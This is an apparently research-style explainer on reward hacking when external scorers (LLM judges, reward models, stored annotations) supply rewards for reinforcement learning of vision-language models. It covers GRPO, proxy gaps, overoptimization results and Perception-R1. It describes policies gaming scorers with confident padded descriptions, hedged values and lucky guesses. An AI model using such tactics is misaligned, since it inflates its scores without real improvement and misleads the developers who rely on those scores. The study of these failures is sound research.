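# Reward hacking when external models supervise the reinforcement learning of vision-language models

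## How another model's judgement becomes a training reward for a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text. People use VLMs to solve geometry problems from diagrams, read charts and answer questions about photographs. After the main training on images and text, developers often add a stage of reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes responses, some procedure scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. Researchers call the model under training the *policy* because it is a probability distribution over responses to an image and a question.

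The scores can come from people, from a simple rule or from another model. People are slow and expensive, and simple rules cover little beyond questions with a short, known answer. Developers who want to reward a VLM for describing an image correctly therefore tend to use another model as the *scorer*, meaning any model outside the policy whose output serves as reward. Scorers make mistakes, and reinforcement learning often exploits them. The policy can then score higher without interpreting images any more accurately, which researchers call reward hacking. One common explanation is that the policy changes during training while the scorer stays the same.

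### Rewarding the final answer

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the policy's final answer with a known correct one. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-R1*, write the usual reward for a response $y$ to a question with correct answer $a$ as

$$r(y,a)=\alpha\, r_f(y)+\beta\, r_a(y,a)$$

Here $r_f$ rewards the right format (reasoning first, then the answer, each inside its own tags), $r_a$ rewards a correct answer, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two terms. The sum includes no learned scorer, which is much of its appeal. *VICO* (2026), a system that generates its own training questions along with computed answers, gives +1 for a correct answer in the right format and −1 otherwise, on the grounds that neural reward models are prone to reward hacking.

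The usual way to turn such rewards into an update is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced it for its DeepSeekMath model. The aim, according to *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), was to cut the cost of an older algorithm, PPO, by removing the second network that PPO trains to estimate how good a response ought to be. GRPO takes its baseline from a group of responses instead. The policy writes $G$ responses to the same prompt, response $i$ earns reward $r_i$, and its *advantage* is

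$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy generates four responses to a question about the length of a side in a diagram. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0. If two answers are correct and two are wrong, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5.

| Response | Reward | Advantage |
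|---|---|---|
| Reads the diagram correctly, answers correctly | 1 | +1 |
| Misreads the diagram, guesses the correct answer | 1 | +1 |
| Reads the diagram correctly, slips in the arithmetic | 0 | −1 |
| Misreads the diagram, answers wrongly | 0 | −1 |

The algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the two correct responses and lowers it in the two wrong ones. For each token it maximises

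$$\min\big[s_t\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(s_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big]-\delta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{ref})$$

where $s_t$ is the token's probability under the updated policy $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. The clipping removes the incentive to move that ratio far from 1 in a single step. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference model $\pi_{ref}$, usually its own starting point, and $\delta$ sets the price of moving away.

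When the reward covers the whole response, every token shares one advantage. In the lucky guess above, the sentence that misdescribes the diagram is therefore reinforced as much as the correct number at the end.

The other feature is that only relative scores count. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as depending entirely on how a response compares with others to the same prompt. A scorer that overrates all four responses by the same amount does no harm, because subtracting the mean removes the error. But dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. Rewards of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1: −0.58 three times and +1.73 once. If four responses are about equally good and the scorer rates one slightly higher for an irrelevant turn of phrase, that difference determines the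 whole update.

### What the answer leaves out

As the table shows, rewarding only the answer is a problem because the reward doesn't depend on whether the policy read the image correctly. The lucky guess gets the same reward as the sound solution. Training also lowers the probability of the response that read the diagram correctly but made an arithmetic error, as it does for the one that got everything wrong.

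Xiao and colleagues report a geometry problem on which the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B referred to a right triangle that does not exist in the figure and still reached the correct answer. After accuracy-only RLVR, it referred to a line segment that does not exist and again answered correctly.

They also tried to measure how common this is. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and its predecessor, Qwen2-VL-7B, on geometry problems with answer-only rewards, then examined the reasoning behind wrong answers on two visual mathematics benchmarks. Misreading the image was still the main source of failure after training. Perception errors caused 78% of the newer model's failures in a sample of 50 from MathVista and 76% in a sample of 25 from MathVerse. For the older model, the figures were 72% and 68%.

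It is unclear whether training improved perception. Xiao and colleagues used 50 MathVista problems to compare each model before and after training. They applied McNemar's test, which counts only the problems on which the two versions differ. Each model had six such problems, split five to one for Qwen2-VL (p = 0.22) and four to two for Qwen2.5-VL (p = 0.69). Six differing problems are too few to support their conclusion that RLVR fails to improve perception effectively. The p-value would fall below 0.05 only if all six pointed the same way, so a moderate improvement would very likely have gone undetected.

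*Thinking with Deltas* (2026) reports tests with the text alone or with a blank image, and interprets the results as a sign that answer rewards can produce a "blind reasoner", a policy that exploits regularities in the wording of questions. A good score without the image shows that the benchmark permits such shortcuts, but does not quite show that the policy ignores the image when it has one. *Artemis* (2025) similarly argues that rewards for the outcome alone tend to reinforce what the model already expects from language, producing reasoning text that reads coherently but has little to do with the image.

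### Four kinds of external signal

The obvious fix is to add a *perception reward* for describing the image correctly, alongside the reward for the answer. No simple program can check free text against a picture, so developers use another model as a scorer. The designs differ mostly in what the scorer receives.

| Signal | What the scorer receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Stored annotations with a judge | The response and a list of text statements about the image, but no image | Yes or no for each statement |
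| VLM judge | The image, the question and the response | A verdict or grade, as its prompt instructs |
| Trained reward model | Usually the image, the question and the response | A learned score for the response, or marks on particular words |
| Text-only reader | The question and the policy's description of the image, but no image | An answer, for comparison with the correct one |

A *judge* is a general-purpose language model or VLM with a prompt that tells it how to assess a response. Xiao and colleagues use a language model as judge, together with stored *visual annotations*, short text statements such as "GE = 10" that a solver needs from the figure. If there are $m$ annotations and $o_j$ is 1 when the judge finds annotation $j$ accurately reflected in the response and 0 otherwise, the perception reward is

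$$r_v=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} o_j$$

If the earlier example has four annotations, the two responses that read the diagram correctly match all four, and the two that misread it match one each. With equal weight on the answer and perception rewards, the total rewards, in the order of the earlier table, are 2, 1.25, 1 and 0.25, and the advantages become +1.4, +0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. The response that misread the diagram but guessed the right answer loses most of its advantage, and the one that read the diagram correctly but answered wrongly loses most of its penalty, as the designers intended.

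If the judge wrongly accepts the lucky guess's description as a match for all four annotations, perhaps because the wording is confident and mentions the right labels, the sound solution and the lucky guess both score 2. Each then has an advantage of about +0.93, and the perception reward no longer separates them. If such wording reliably misleads the judge, training will make it more common.

A VLM judge can compare the response with the image itself, so it could catch false statements that no annotation covers. But if it misreads the image, it rewards the policy for agreeing with the misreading. Xiao and colleagues withheld the image from their judge partly because they expected a multimodal reward model to introduce additional reward hacking. *Thinking with Deltas* similarly objects that external judges often pass on their own biases and limitations.

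Developers fit the weights of a trained reward model to the task of scoring. In the standard recipe, people compare pairs of responses and the model learns to give each response a score $r_\phi$, such that the probability of preferring response $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))$, where $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A single score for a whole response is a coarse signal, and *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) treats it as easy to exploit. Its scorer, PERCEVAL, marks the tokens that contribute to a hallucination (a statement the image does not support), and training lowers the advantage of only those tokens.

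The text-only reader tries to answer the question from the description alone, and the policy earns the reward if that answer is correct. Unlike the other models, the reader doesn't rate the description. The reward tests whether the description is sufficient to answer the question, which is close to accuracy but not the same, because a description that simply contains the answer would pass.

### Proxy reward, reward hacking and distribution shift

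All these scores are substitutes for something nobody can compute during training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls what the developers actually want from response $y$ to input $x$ the *true objective*, $r^{\star}(x,y)$, and the score that training maximises the *proxy reward*, $\tilde r(x,y)$. It calls the difference $r^{\star}-\tilde r$ the proxy gap. This gap need not be harmful, but it becomes so when the proxy ranks responses in a different order from the true objective. GRPO only compares responses with one another, so a wrong ranking leads directly to a wrong update.

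*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward without improving the true objective, or while harming it, as *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it. Some theorists use the term only when the true objective gets worse, but the milder case also matters for perception rewards, because a policy that earns more reward without perceiving better defeats the reward's purpose. Detecting hacking under either definition requires an independent measure of success, because the reward can rise whether the policy is learning to perceive better or only learning to produce what the judge scores highly.

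Wang and colleagues argue that the answer check in RLVR is also a proxy. The check is objective, but it covers only the final answer, so a model can earn the reward with a lucky guess. They therefore dispute the common assumption that verifiable rewards are safe from hacking.

*Distribution shift* here means a difference between the responses a scorer judges reliably and those the policy now produces. Wang and colleagues describe how it could lead to reward hacking. Early in training, a high proxy reward correlates with real quality. Strong optimisation then moves the policy towards kinds of response that were rare in the scorer's training data, and the score for these depends mostly on superficial signs of quality.

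This is plausible, but reward hacking can also occur when the judge stays equally accurate on each kind of response. A judge may already overrate confident descriptions at the start of training, when the policy writes only a few of them. GRPO will reinforce these descriptions, and the reward will rise because the policy writes more confidently, even if its descriptions are no better. Changes in the policy's responses also don't always make a scorer less reliable. For example, an exact-match check on a number works as well at the end of training as at the start.

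### The claim that external signals cause the shift

The first version of the abstract for Vision-SR1, a method in which the VLM grades its own perception, made a much more definite claim in August 2025. It said that because external signals cannot adapt to the evolving policy, "they cause distributional shifts that can ...". The paper's page at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, has the same wording under the longer title *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition and Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*.

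In the conference proceedings abstract of *Vision-SR1*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) object instead that external signals "can introduce high latency cost" and that external visual reward models need extra processors. The abstract no longer mentions distributional shift or reward hacking, but the paper's introduction still does, citing Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in support. The new abstract is therefore not a retraction, though none of the versions explains the change.

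The two complaints need different evidence. Latency can be measured directly. The older sentence makes a two-step causal claim: a signal that cannot adapt produces a shift, and the shift can produce hacking. Only the second step is hedged. The first is also slightly inaccurate if read literally, because the policy's own updates change the responses, while the fixed scorer does not adapt to them.

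The meaning of "cannot adapt" also depends on the signal. A stored annotation such as "GE = 10" remains true whatever the policy writes, but the judge might become less reliable at matching new wording to it. With a trained reward model, the learned score itself might become wrong. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied trained reward models for text, so their paper is most relevant to the second case. Whether their findings extend to images, and to judges with a list of annotations, remains to be tested. Such a test would compare the scorer's verdicts with human labels on responses from early and late in training, to see whether its errors increase and whether the reward continues to rise after perception has stopped improving.

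## Why a fixed scorer becomes less reliable as the policy changes

A scorer with fixed weights gives the same image and response the same score throughout training, apart from random variation in a prompted judge. Its error on any particular response therefore can't grow. But training changes how often the policy writes each response, and that alone can make a scorer that was right about nearly all of the policy's responses wrong about most of them.

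### The gap is an average over the policy's current responses

For an input $x$ (an image and a question) and a response $y$, let the scorer's error be $e(x,y)=\tilde r(x,y)-r^{\star}(x,y)$. This is the proxy gap with its sign reversed, so a positive error means that the scorer overrates the response. If the policy $\pi$ writes $y$ with probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^{\star}]=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,e(x,y)$$

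The left side is the difference between the average reward, which developers can plot during training, and the average quality, which they usually can't. The right side is the scorer's error averaged over the policy's current responses. Between the starting policy $\pi_0$ and a later policy $\pi_t$, the difference changes by

$$\sum_y \big[\pi_t(y\mid x)-\pi_0(y\mid x)\big]\,e(x,y)$$

With a fixed scorer, only the probabilities in the brackets change. If the error were the same for every response, the sum would be zero, because probabilities add up to 1 and so their changes cancel. The gap widens when training moves probability towards responses that the scorer overrates more than the rest. Training tends to do this because the algorithm reinforces high-scoring responses whether the score comes from quality or from overrating.

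### A worked example

Suppose a policy writes three kinds of image description. Accurate descriptions are correct and fairly complete, partial ones are correct but leave things out, and padded ones contain a few correct details among many confidently stated inventions. The scorer rates the first two kinds correctly but is badly wrong about padded descriptions. All the numbers in this example are invented.

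| Description | Share at the start | Proxy score | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Partial | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Padded | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Let training maximise the average proxy score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy. Here $\beta$ is the price of moving away, the role that $\delta$ has in the GRPO formula. The best policy under this objective has a known form. It multiplies each starting share by $\exp(\tilde r/\beta)$ and divides by the total so that the shares add up to 1:

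$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,\exp(\tilde r(y)/\beta)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,\exp(\tilde r(y')/\beta)}$$

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes this as an idealised form of KL-regularised reinforcement learning. A real training run may not reach this ideal. A smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation.

| Policy | Accurate | Partial | Padded | Mean proxy score | Mean true value | Gap |
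|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.390 | 0.010 | 0.684 | 0.677 | 0.007 |
| β = 0.10 | 0.928 | 0.030 | 0.042 | 0.795 | 0.766 | 0.029 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.889 | 0.001 | 0.109 | 0.811 | 0.734 | 0.077 |
| β = 0.02 | 0.288 | 0.000 | 0.712 | 0.871 | 0.373 | 0.498 |

Mild optimisation helps because it mostly replaces partial descriptions with accurate ones. Once the partial descriptions are nearly gone, the policy can raise its score only by padding descriptions. As $\beta$ falls, the proxy score keeps rising, but the true value peaks near $\beta=0.10$ and drops below its starting level when $\beta$ is less than about 0.036. In every row, the gap between the proxy score and the true value is 0.7 times the share of padded descriptions.

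The correlation between score and true value also depends on the policy. It is 0.89 across the starting responses, about zero at $\beta=0.10$ and −0.92 at $\beta=0.05$. This determines whether further optimisation helps, since for policies of this form

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r^{\star}]}{d(1/\beta)}=\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(r^{\star},\tilde r)$$

The true value rises while score and quality correlate among the policy's *current* responses, and falls once they don't. A high correlation measured before training describes only the initial policy's responses.

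*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to that starting point. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy brings the true reward below the base policy's level. By that definition, the policy at $\beta=0.02$ is hacking and the one at $\beta=0.05$ is not, although the policy at $\beta=0.05$ is already past the peak and would get worse with more training.

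Small values of $\beta$ are dangerous because the error is divided by $\beta$ and then exponentiated. At $\beta=0.05$, an error of 0.7 multiplies the weight of padded descriptions by $e^{14}$, about 1.2 million, compared with training on the true values. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) gives a general bound of the same form on how far the best policy for an imperfect reward can be from the best policy for the true one. The bound subtracts from the error whatever constant makes the bound smallest, so an error that is equal everywhere does not affect it.

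### Common errors, rare errors and unfamiliar responses

A gap that grows during training can come from errors that were common from the start. If padded descriptions had made up 40% of the starting responses, the gap would have been 0.28 before the first update. Training would widen it, but the scorer's initial errors would not depend on any change in the policy. People could find the problem by labelling a modest sample of the starting policy's responses.

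In the worked example, optimisation makes rare errors common. These errors are easy to miss at the start, because a random sample of 100 starting responses contains one padded description on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. GRPO can still reinforce them because it compares scores within each group. If seven accurate descriptions score 0.8 and one padded description scores 0.9, the padded one gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. With groups of eight, about 8% of groups contain at least one padded description at the start, and the proportion increases as training reinforces them.

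The scorer can also be wrong about responses unlike any that its developers used to build or test it. The starting policy almost never writes such responses, so a sample of reasonable size would not show how the scorer treats them. Reinforcement learning can still lead the policy to write them, because each update changes the policy that writes the next batch, and many small updates can add up to a large change. When the scorer has to extrapolate in this way, the problem most closely matches the distributional shift described in Vision-SR1's first abstract and by Wang and colleagues.

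Rare and unfamiliar responses differ by degree, but the distinction affects how to test a scorer. In the worked example, overall accuracy would fall even though the scorer scores each kind of description exactly as before. A test therefore has to compare early and late responses of the same kind, and separately examine late responses with no early counterpart.

### Why a low average error is weak protection

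Developers usually validate a scorer by measuring its average error on a fixed set of responses. In the worked example the mean squared error under the starting policy, $\varepsilon^2$, is only 0.0049. Whether that is reassuring depends on how much more often the later policy writes the responses behind the error. One measure of this is the coverage coefficient

$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

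$C^{\pi}$ equals 1 for the starting policy and increases as the new policy concentrates on responses that used to be rare. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gap is at most $\sqrt{C^{\pi}\varepsilon^2}$. In the example, $C^{\pi}$ is 2.5 at $\beta=0.05$, where the limit is 0.11 and the actual gap is 0.077. With stronger optimisation, at $\beta=0.02$, $C^{\pi}$ rises to 51 and the limit to 0.50, and the actual gap of 0.498 is nearly as large as this average error allows.

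Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a result in the other direction. They consider algorithms that draw responses from a fixed base policy, look up their proxy scores and choose what to return. For any such algorithm, and any $C^{\star}$ from 16 up to the largest coverage coefficient possible, there is a true reward and a scorer with mean squared error at most $\varepsilon^2$ for which the algorithm falls short of some comparison policy, with coverage coefficient at most $C^{\star}$, by at least

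$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C^{\star}\varepsilon^2}$$

The square root arises because the scorer can be wrong by $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$ about a kind of response that makes up a fraction $1/C$ of the base policy's output, while its mean squared error stays at $\varepsilon^2$. If that fraction is 1% and $\varepsilon^2=0.0049$, the error can be 0.7. It is impossible to tell from the score whether these responses are much better or much worse than they look, so an algorithm may lose a lot of quality whether it favors or avoids them. The proven minimum loss in this case is 0.175, a quarter of 0.7.

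This is a worst case, and it doesn't show how often real scorers have such badly placed errors. But Huang and colleagues also observed the pattern in practice with best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose and then fell as *n* increased, while the chosen responses still had high proxy scores.

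### What ages when the reference is a stored annotation

A stored annotation such as "GE = 10" stays true throughout training because the figure it describes doesn't change. When a judge checks responses against a list of such annotations, as in Perception-R1, any loss of reliability must come from what the list covers or from how the judge matches it to new wording in the policy's responses.

Suppose the list has four annotations. An early response makes five statements about the figure, of which four match the list. A later response makes the same four statements and adds eight others, five of them false. Both earn a perception reward of 1. The judge has made no mistake, but the share of statements that can be checked against the list has fallen from four fifths to one third. The reward neither favours nor discourages false additions, so this drift needs another cause, for example if longer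 descriptions happen to match more annotations.

Matching can fail even for facts on the list. A judge will probably accept the paraphrase "the segment from G to E measures ten units". It might also accept "GE is 10, or perhaps 12", so a policy could earn reward by listing several values without reading the right one. If the starting policy rarely hedged like this, testing the judge on early responses would provide little evidence about the problem. To test for it, people would have to redo the matching on responses from late in training, but they wouldn't need to recheck the annotations.

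A VLM judge has to read the image again for every response, because it has no stored reference that stays true. The image doesn't change, but as the policy changes, its responses may make claims about details that the judge reads badly.

### The frozen reward model in Atari

Concern about fixed scorers is older than reinforcement learning for VLMs. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) discussed it under the heading of feedback distribution. They noted that machine learning models typically make meaningful predictions only on inputs from their training distribution. But a reward model should also be accurate about states the agent has never visited, so that it can draw the agent towards untried good behaviour and keep it away from untried bad behaviour. They considered distribution shift a more serious problem for the reward model than for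 the policy, since further training can sometimes repair a policy as long as the reward model is intact. They knew of no principled solution, but suggested detecting unfamiliar inputs and deferring to a person, or widening the training data.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games without giving them the game score. A neural network learned a reward from comparisons between pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs, a program that knew the true score made the comparisons, up to 6,800 of them. Normally the reward model kept learning from new clips as the agent improved. In one experiment, they froze the fully trained reward model from the best run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The frozen model's reward rose during training, while the real game score fell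 sharply.

The evidence of hacking is unusually direct, because an Atari game has a true score that doesn't depend on the reward model. The cause is less clear, because the frozen run differed from the normal runs in two ways: the reward model stopped learning, and the agent started again from scratch. A new agent may pass through situations that the original agent never met, and the reward model could have been wrong about those all along. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Duan and colleagues) examines this problem with new agents, called relearning failure, by reusing learned reward models to train randomly initialised policies in small tabular problems and continuous control tasks.

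VLM training starts from a capable model, so a failure that depends on a random start may not carry over. But a developer who uses a reward model built on another system's responses is in a similar position. A VLM also has more freedom than an Atari agent in one respect, because it can write any string of text, while an Atari agent can mislead a reward model only with screens it can reach by playing.

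### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's measurements

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the most detailed measurements of a fixed scorer under optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which Vision-SR1 cites in its introduction. They worked at OpenAI with text models from the GPT-3 family. Collecting enough human judgements to measure the true objective throughout optimisation would have been very expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. The gold model compared pairs of responses to produce 100,000 comparisons. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these comparisons, holding out a tenth for validation. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

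They used two methods of optimisation: best-of-*n* sampling and reinforcement learning with PPO. For both, they measured distance from the starting policy as $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. For best-of-*n* the KL divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 6 nats (KL measured with natural logarithms) for *n* = 1,000. If the starting policy's average gold score is zero, the gold score at distance $d$ follows

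$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(a_{\text{bon}}-b_{\text{bon}}\,d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a_{\text{RL}}-b_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants (they call them $\alpha$ and $\beta$). The $a$ term describes the initial gain, and the $b$ term makes the gain slow and then reverse. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and is back to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero about 2.7 times further out. It can't be right very close to the start, where the formula gives an infinite slope.

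Gao and colleagues chose these empirical fits after trying several forms. But they settled on the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

For reinforcement learning, $a$ could stay the same across proxy sizes while $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so the gold score peaked later and higher with larger proxies. More training data also raised the gold score, though the constants followed no clean pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were little better than chance. Four times as much data helped substantially, but four passes over the same data were no better than one. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

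Aouad and colleagues varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and found that the highest gold score reached by best-of-*n*, measured with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, grows roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For their smallest proxy, $\log M$ fits about as well, with an R² of 0.990 against 0.992 for $\sqrt{\log M}$. Their theory implies that the KL budget should grow only like $\log M$, so even a large increase in data justifies only a little more optimisation. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, so the result hasn't yet been tested on a policy that training has changed.

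Gao and colleagues also tested the usual safeguard, a penalty on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. At a given divergence, the penalty allowed a higher proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. It only made the run settle earlier, much like early stopping. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings, and they ran their other reinforcement learning experiments without the penalty.

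Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analyse theoretically when such a penalty can protect true quality. If the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy score with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, yet are no better than it. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality is itself light-tailed and unbounded, relaxing the penalty makes true quality grow without limit. The two open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed. A perception reward between 0 and 1 is bounded, which rules out the heavy-tailed case. But the scores in the worked example are bounded too, and the true value still collapses because the errors all fall on bad descriptions. Independence is the doubtful assumption,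 and Kwa and colleagues themselves think it does not hold in practice.

Gao and colleagues show that if a proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, a constant fraction of every gain in proxy score would be real, so the gold score would always rise. In their experiments it fell, and they expect the main cause to be that the scorer fails outside its training distribution. For example, a scorer may have learned that longer answers are better, and the policy then starts to write answers far longer than any in the training data. None of their experiments isolates this cause. The worked example has a similar rise and fall without any unfamiliar responses. In best-of-*n*, the starting policy wrote every response that the scorer picks, so rare errors are enough to explain a fall, although a response chosen from 60,000 may resemble few responses in the scorer's training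 data.

### From text to images

The algebra above applies whether or not the input includes an image. If a scorer overrates some of a VLM's responses, training can exploit those errors in the same way, and it is reasonable to expect that training hard enough against the scorer will eventually do harm. To that extent, a study of text models supports the concern about VLMs.

Gao and colleagues' experiments offer less support for the claim that the problem arises because external signals cannot adapt. Every scorer they tested was fixed, and they considered periodic updates only by extrapolating from their formula, so the experiments can't show how much of the decline adaptation would prevent. The problem also doesn't require an external scorer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits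 methods that train the policy directly on preference data, without a separate proxy reward model. That study used win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of the gold score.

The scorers also differ in their training data. Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on comparisons between the policy's own responses, which gave each proxy an initial advantage in scoring that kind of text. A general-purpose judge lacks this advantage, so its scores may be unreliable from the first step rather than becoming so as the policy changes. But its training data is far broader, so fewer of the later responses may be unlike what it was trained on. It is hard to predict which effect is larger.

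With images, a scorer can also misjudge text because it misreads the picture, an error that text-only experiments can't contain. The policy controls only the text, since the pictures come from a fixed training set, but the scorer's error depends on how the text relates to the picture. A VLM judge that cannot read a small label may accept any confident claim about it, even one in ordinary wording. In Gao and colleagues' setup, the gold model and the proxies scored the same text, with no picture to misread. If training also checks the final answer, that check may penalise some false descriptions, but not those followed by a correct guess.

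Even if the same curve applies to VLMs, it may peak at a different KL distance. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for a comparable amount of optimisation, and they advise against using KL to compare methods. A developer therefore can't use the distance at which the gold score peaked in those experiments as a stopping point for a VLM trained with GRPO.

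## Rewards from stored image annotations checked by a language model

A scorer that misreads images can rely less on its own reading if it also receives written facts about them. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) supplements a trained reward model with such facts. Xiao and colleagues relied on the written facts alone in Perception-R1.

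### Captions as extra evidence for a reward model

Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train LLaVA, an open VLM. Crowdworkers compared 10,000 pairs of responses, looking mainly for hallucinations, at a cost of about $3,000, and the reward model was trained on these comparisons. It started from a fine-tuned LLaVA model, so it shared the policy's weaknesses in reading images. In early experiments, it sometimes failed to detect the policy's hallucinations.

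Developers of text models had dealt with such problems by collecting new human comparisons as the policy changed. Sun and colleagues thought this could be costly and might not make the reward model much better at judging images. Instead, they gave the reward model five captions of each photograph, or three written explanations of the answer, during both training and scoring. They also penalized long responses and wrong answers to questions with a known answer.

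| Training of the 7-billion-parameter policy | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Plain RLHF | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| RLHF with added facts and penalties | 94.1 | 2.1 |

GPT-4 grades both benchmarks. LLaVA-Bench measures the general quality of answers, while MMHal-Bench has 96 questions designed to provoke false claims about images. Plain RLHF raised the quality score a lot but did not change the hallucination score. According to Sun and colleagues, the policy had learned to write longer responses, which the reward model favoured, rather than more accurate ones. The version with added facts improved both scores. How much the captions contributed is unclear, because that version also had the penalties, and short or evasive answers can do well on MMHal-Bench.

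### How Perception-R1 gets its annotations

Perception-R1 uses the written facts as a checklist rather than as supporting evidence. (An unrelated April 2025 paper with the same name, *Perception-R1: Pioneering Perception Policy with Reinforcement Learning*, studies rule-based rewards.) Xiao and colleagues started with the 2,101 training problems of Geometry3K, a set of geometry questions with diagrams. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a proprietary VLM from Google, wrote a worked solution to each problem, and they kept the solutions that reached the correct answer. Qwen2.5-32B, a text-only language model, then extracted the statements about the diagram that were not already in the problem. This left 1,442 annotated problems.

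The filter can let through the same lucky guesses that Perception-R1 is supposed to discourage. Xiao and colleagues therefore examined 100 examples by hand and found minor perceptual errors in four, which they report as 96% accuracy. Four errors in 100 examples are compatible with a true error rate of about 1% to 10%. The check also looked for errors but not omissions, so a list could pass while leaving out half of the diagram.

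Some annotations don't require looking at the image. In a sample of 99 annotations from Geometry3K, 82% contained information available only from the diagram, 10% required some inference and 8% repeated the problem text. In GeoQA+, another geometry dataset, only 25% of the annotations were purely visual, which Xiao and colleagues give as their main reason for choosing Geometry3K. On GeoQA+, most of the "perception" reward would have gone to reasoning or copying the question.

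### Scoring one response by hand

Qwen2.5-32B is also the judge during training. Its prompt includes a worked example that lists three annotations for the problem of finding $f$ in a parallelogram.

| Annotation | What the response contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| JKLM is a parallelogram | "the parallelogram", without the letters | 0 |
| Side JK is 3f − 6 | The same expression | 1 |
| Side ML is 2f + 8 | The same expression | 1 |

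The perception reward $r_v$ is the share of annotations found, here 2/3. The total reward is

$$r = 0.1\,r_f + 0.9\,r_a + 0.7\,r_v + r_p$$

where $r_f$ and $r_a$ are the format and answer rewards from RLVR and $r_p$ is a penalty for repetition. The response sets $3f-6$ equal to $2f+8$ and correctly finds $f=14$. If it also had the right format and no repetition, it would earn $0.1+0.9+0.7\times\tfrac23\approx1.47$ out of a possible 1.7.

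The first verdict is strict. The response treats JK and ML as equal because they are opposite sides of a parallelogram, so it has clearly identified the shape. Adding the sentence "JKLM is a parallelogram" would earn another 0.23 without improving perception.

With these weights, a correctly formatted response earns 1.0 if it answers correctly but matches no annotations, and 0.8 if it answers wrongly but matches all of them, so the perception reward can't make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. It has most influence when the responses in a group are all correct or all wrong. If format and repetition don't vary either, the advantages depend only on $r_v$, and its weight $\gamma$ (0.7 here) cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

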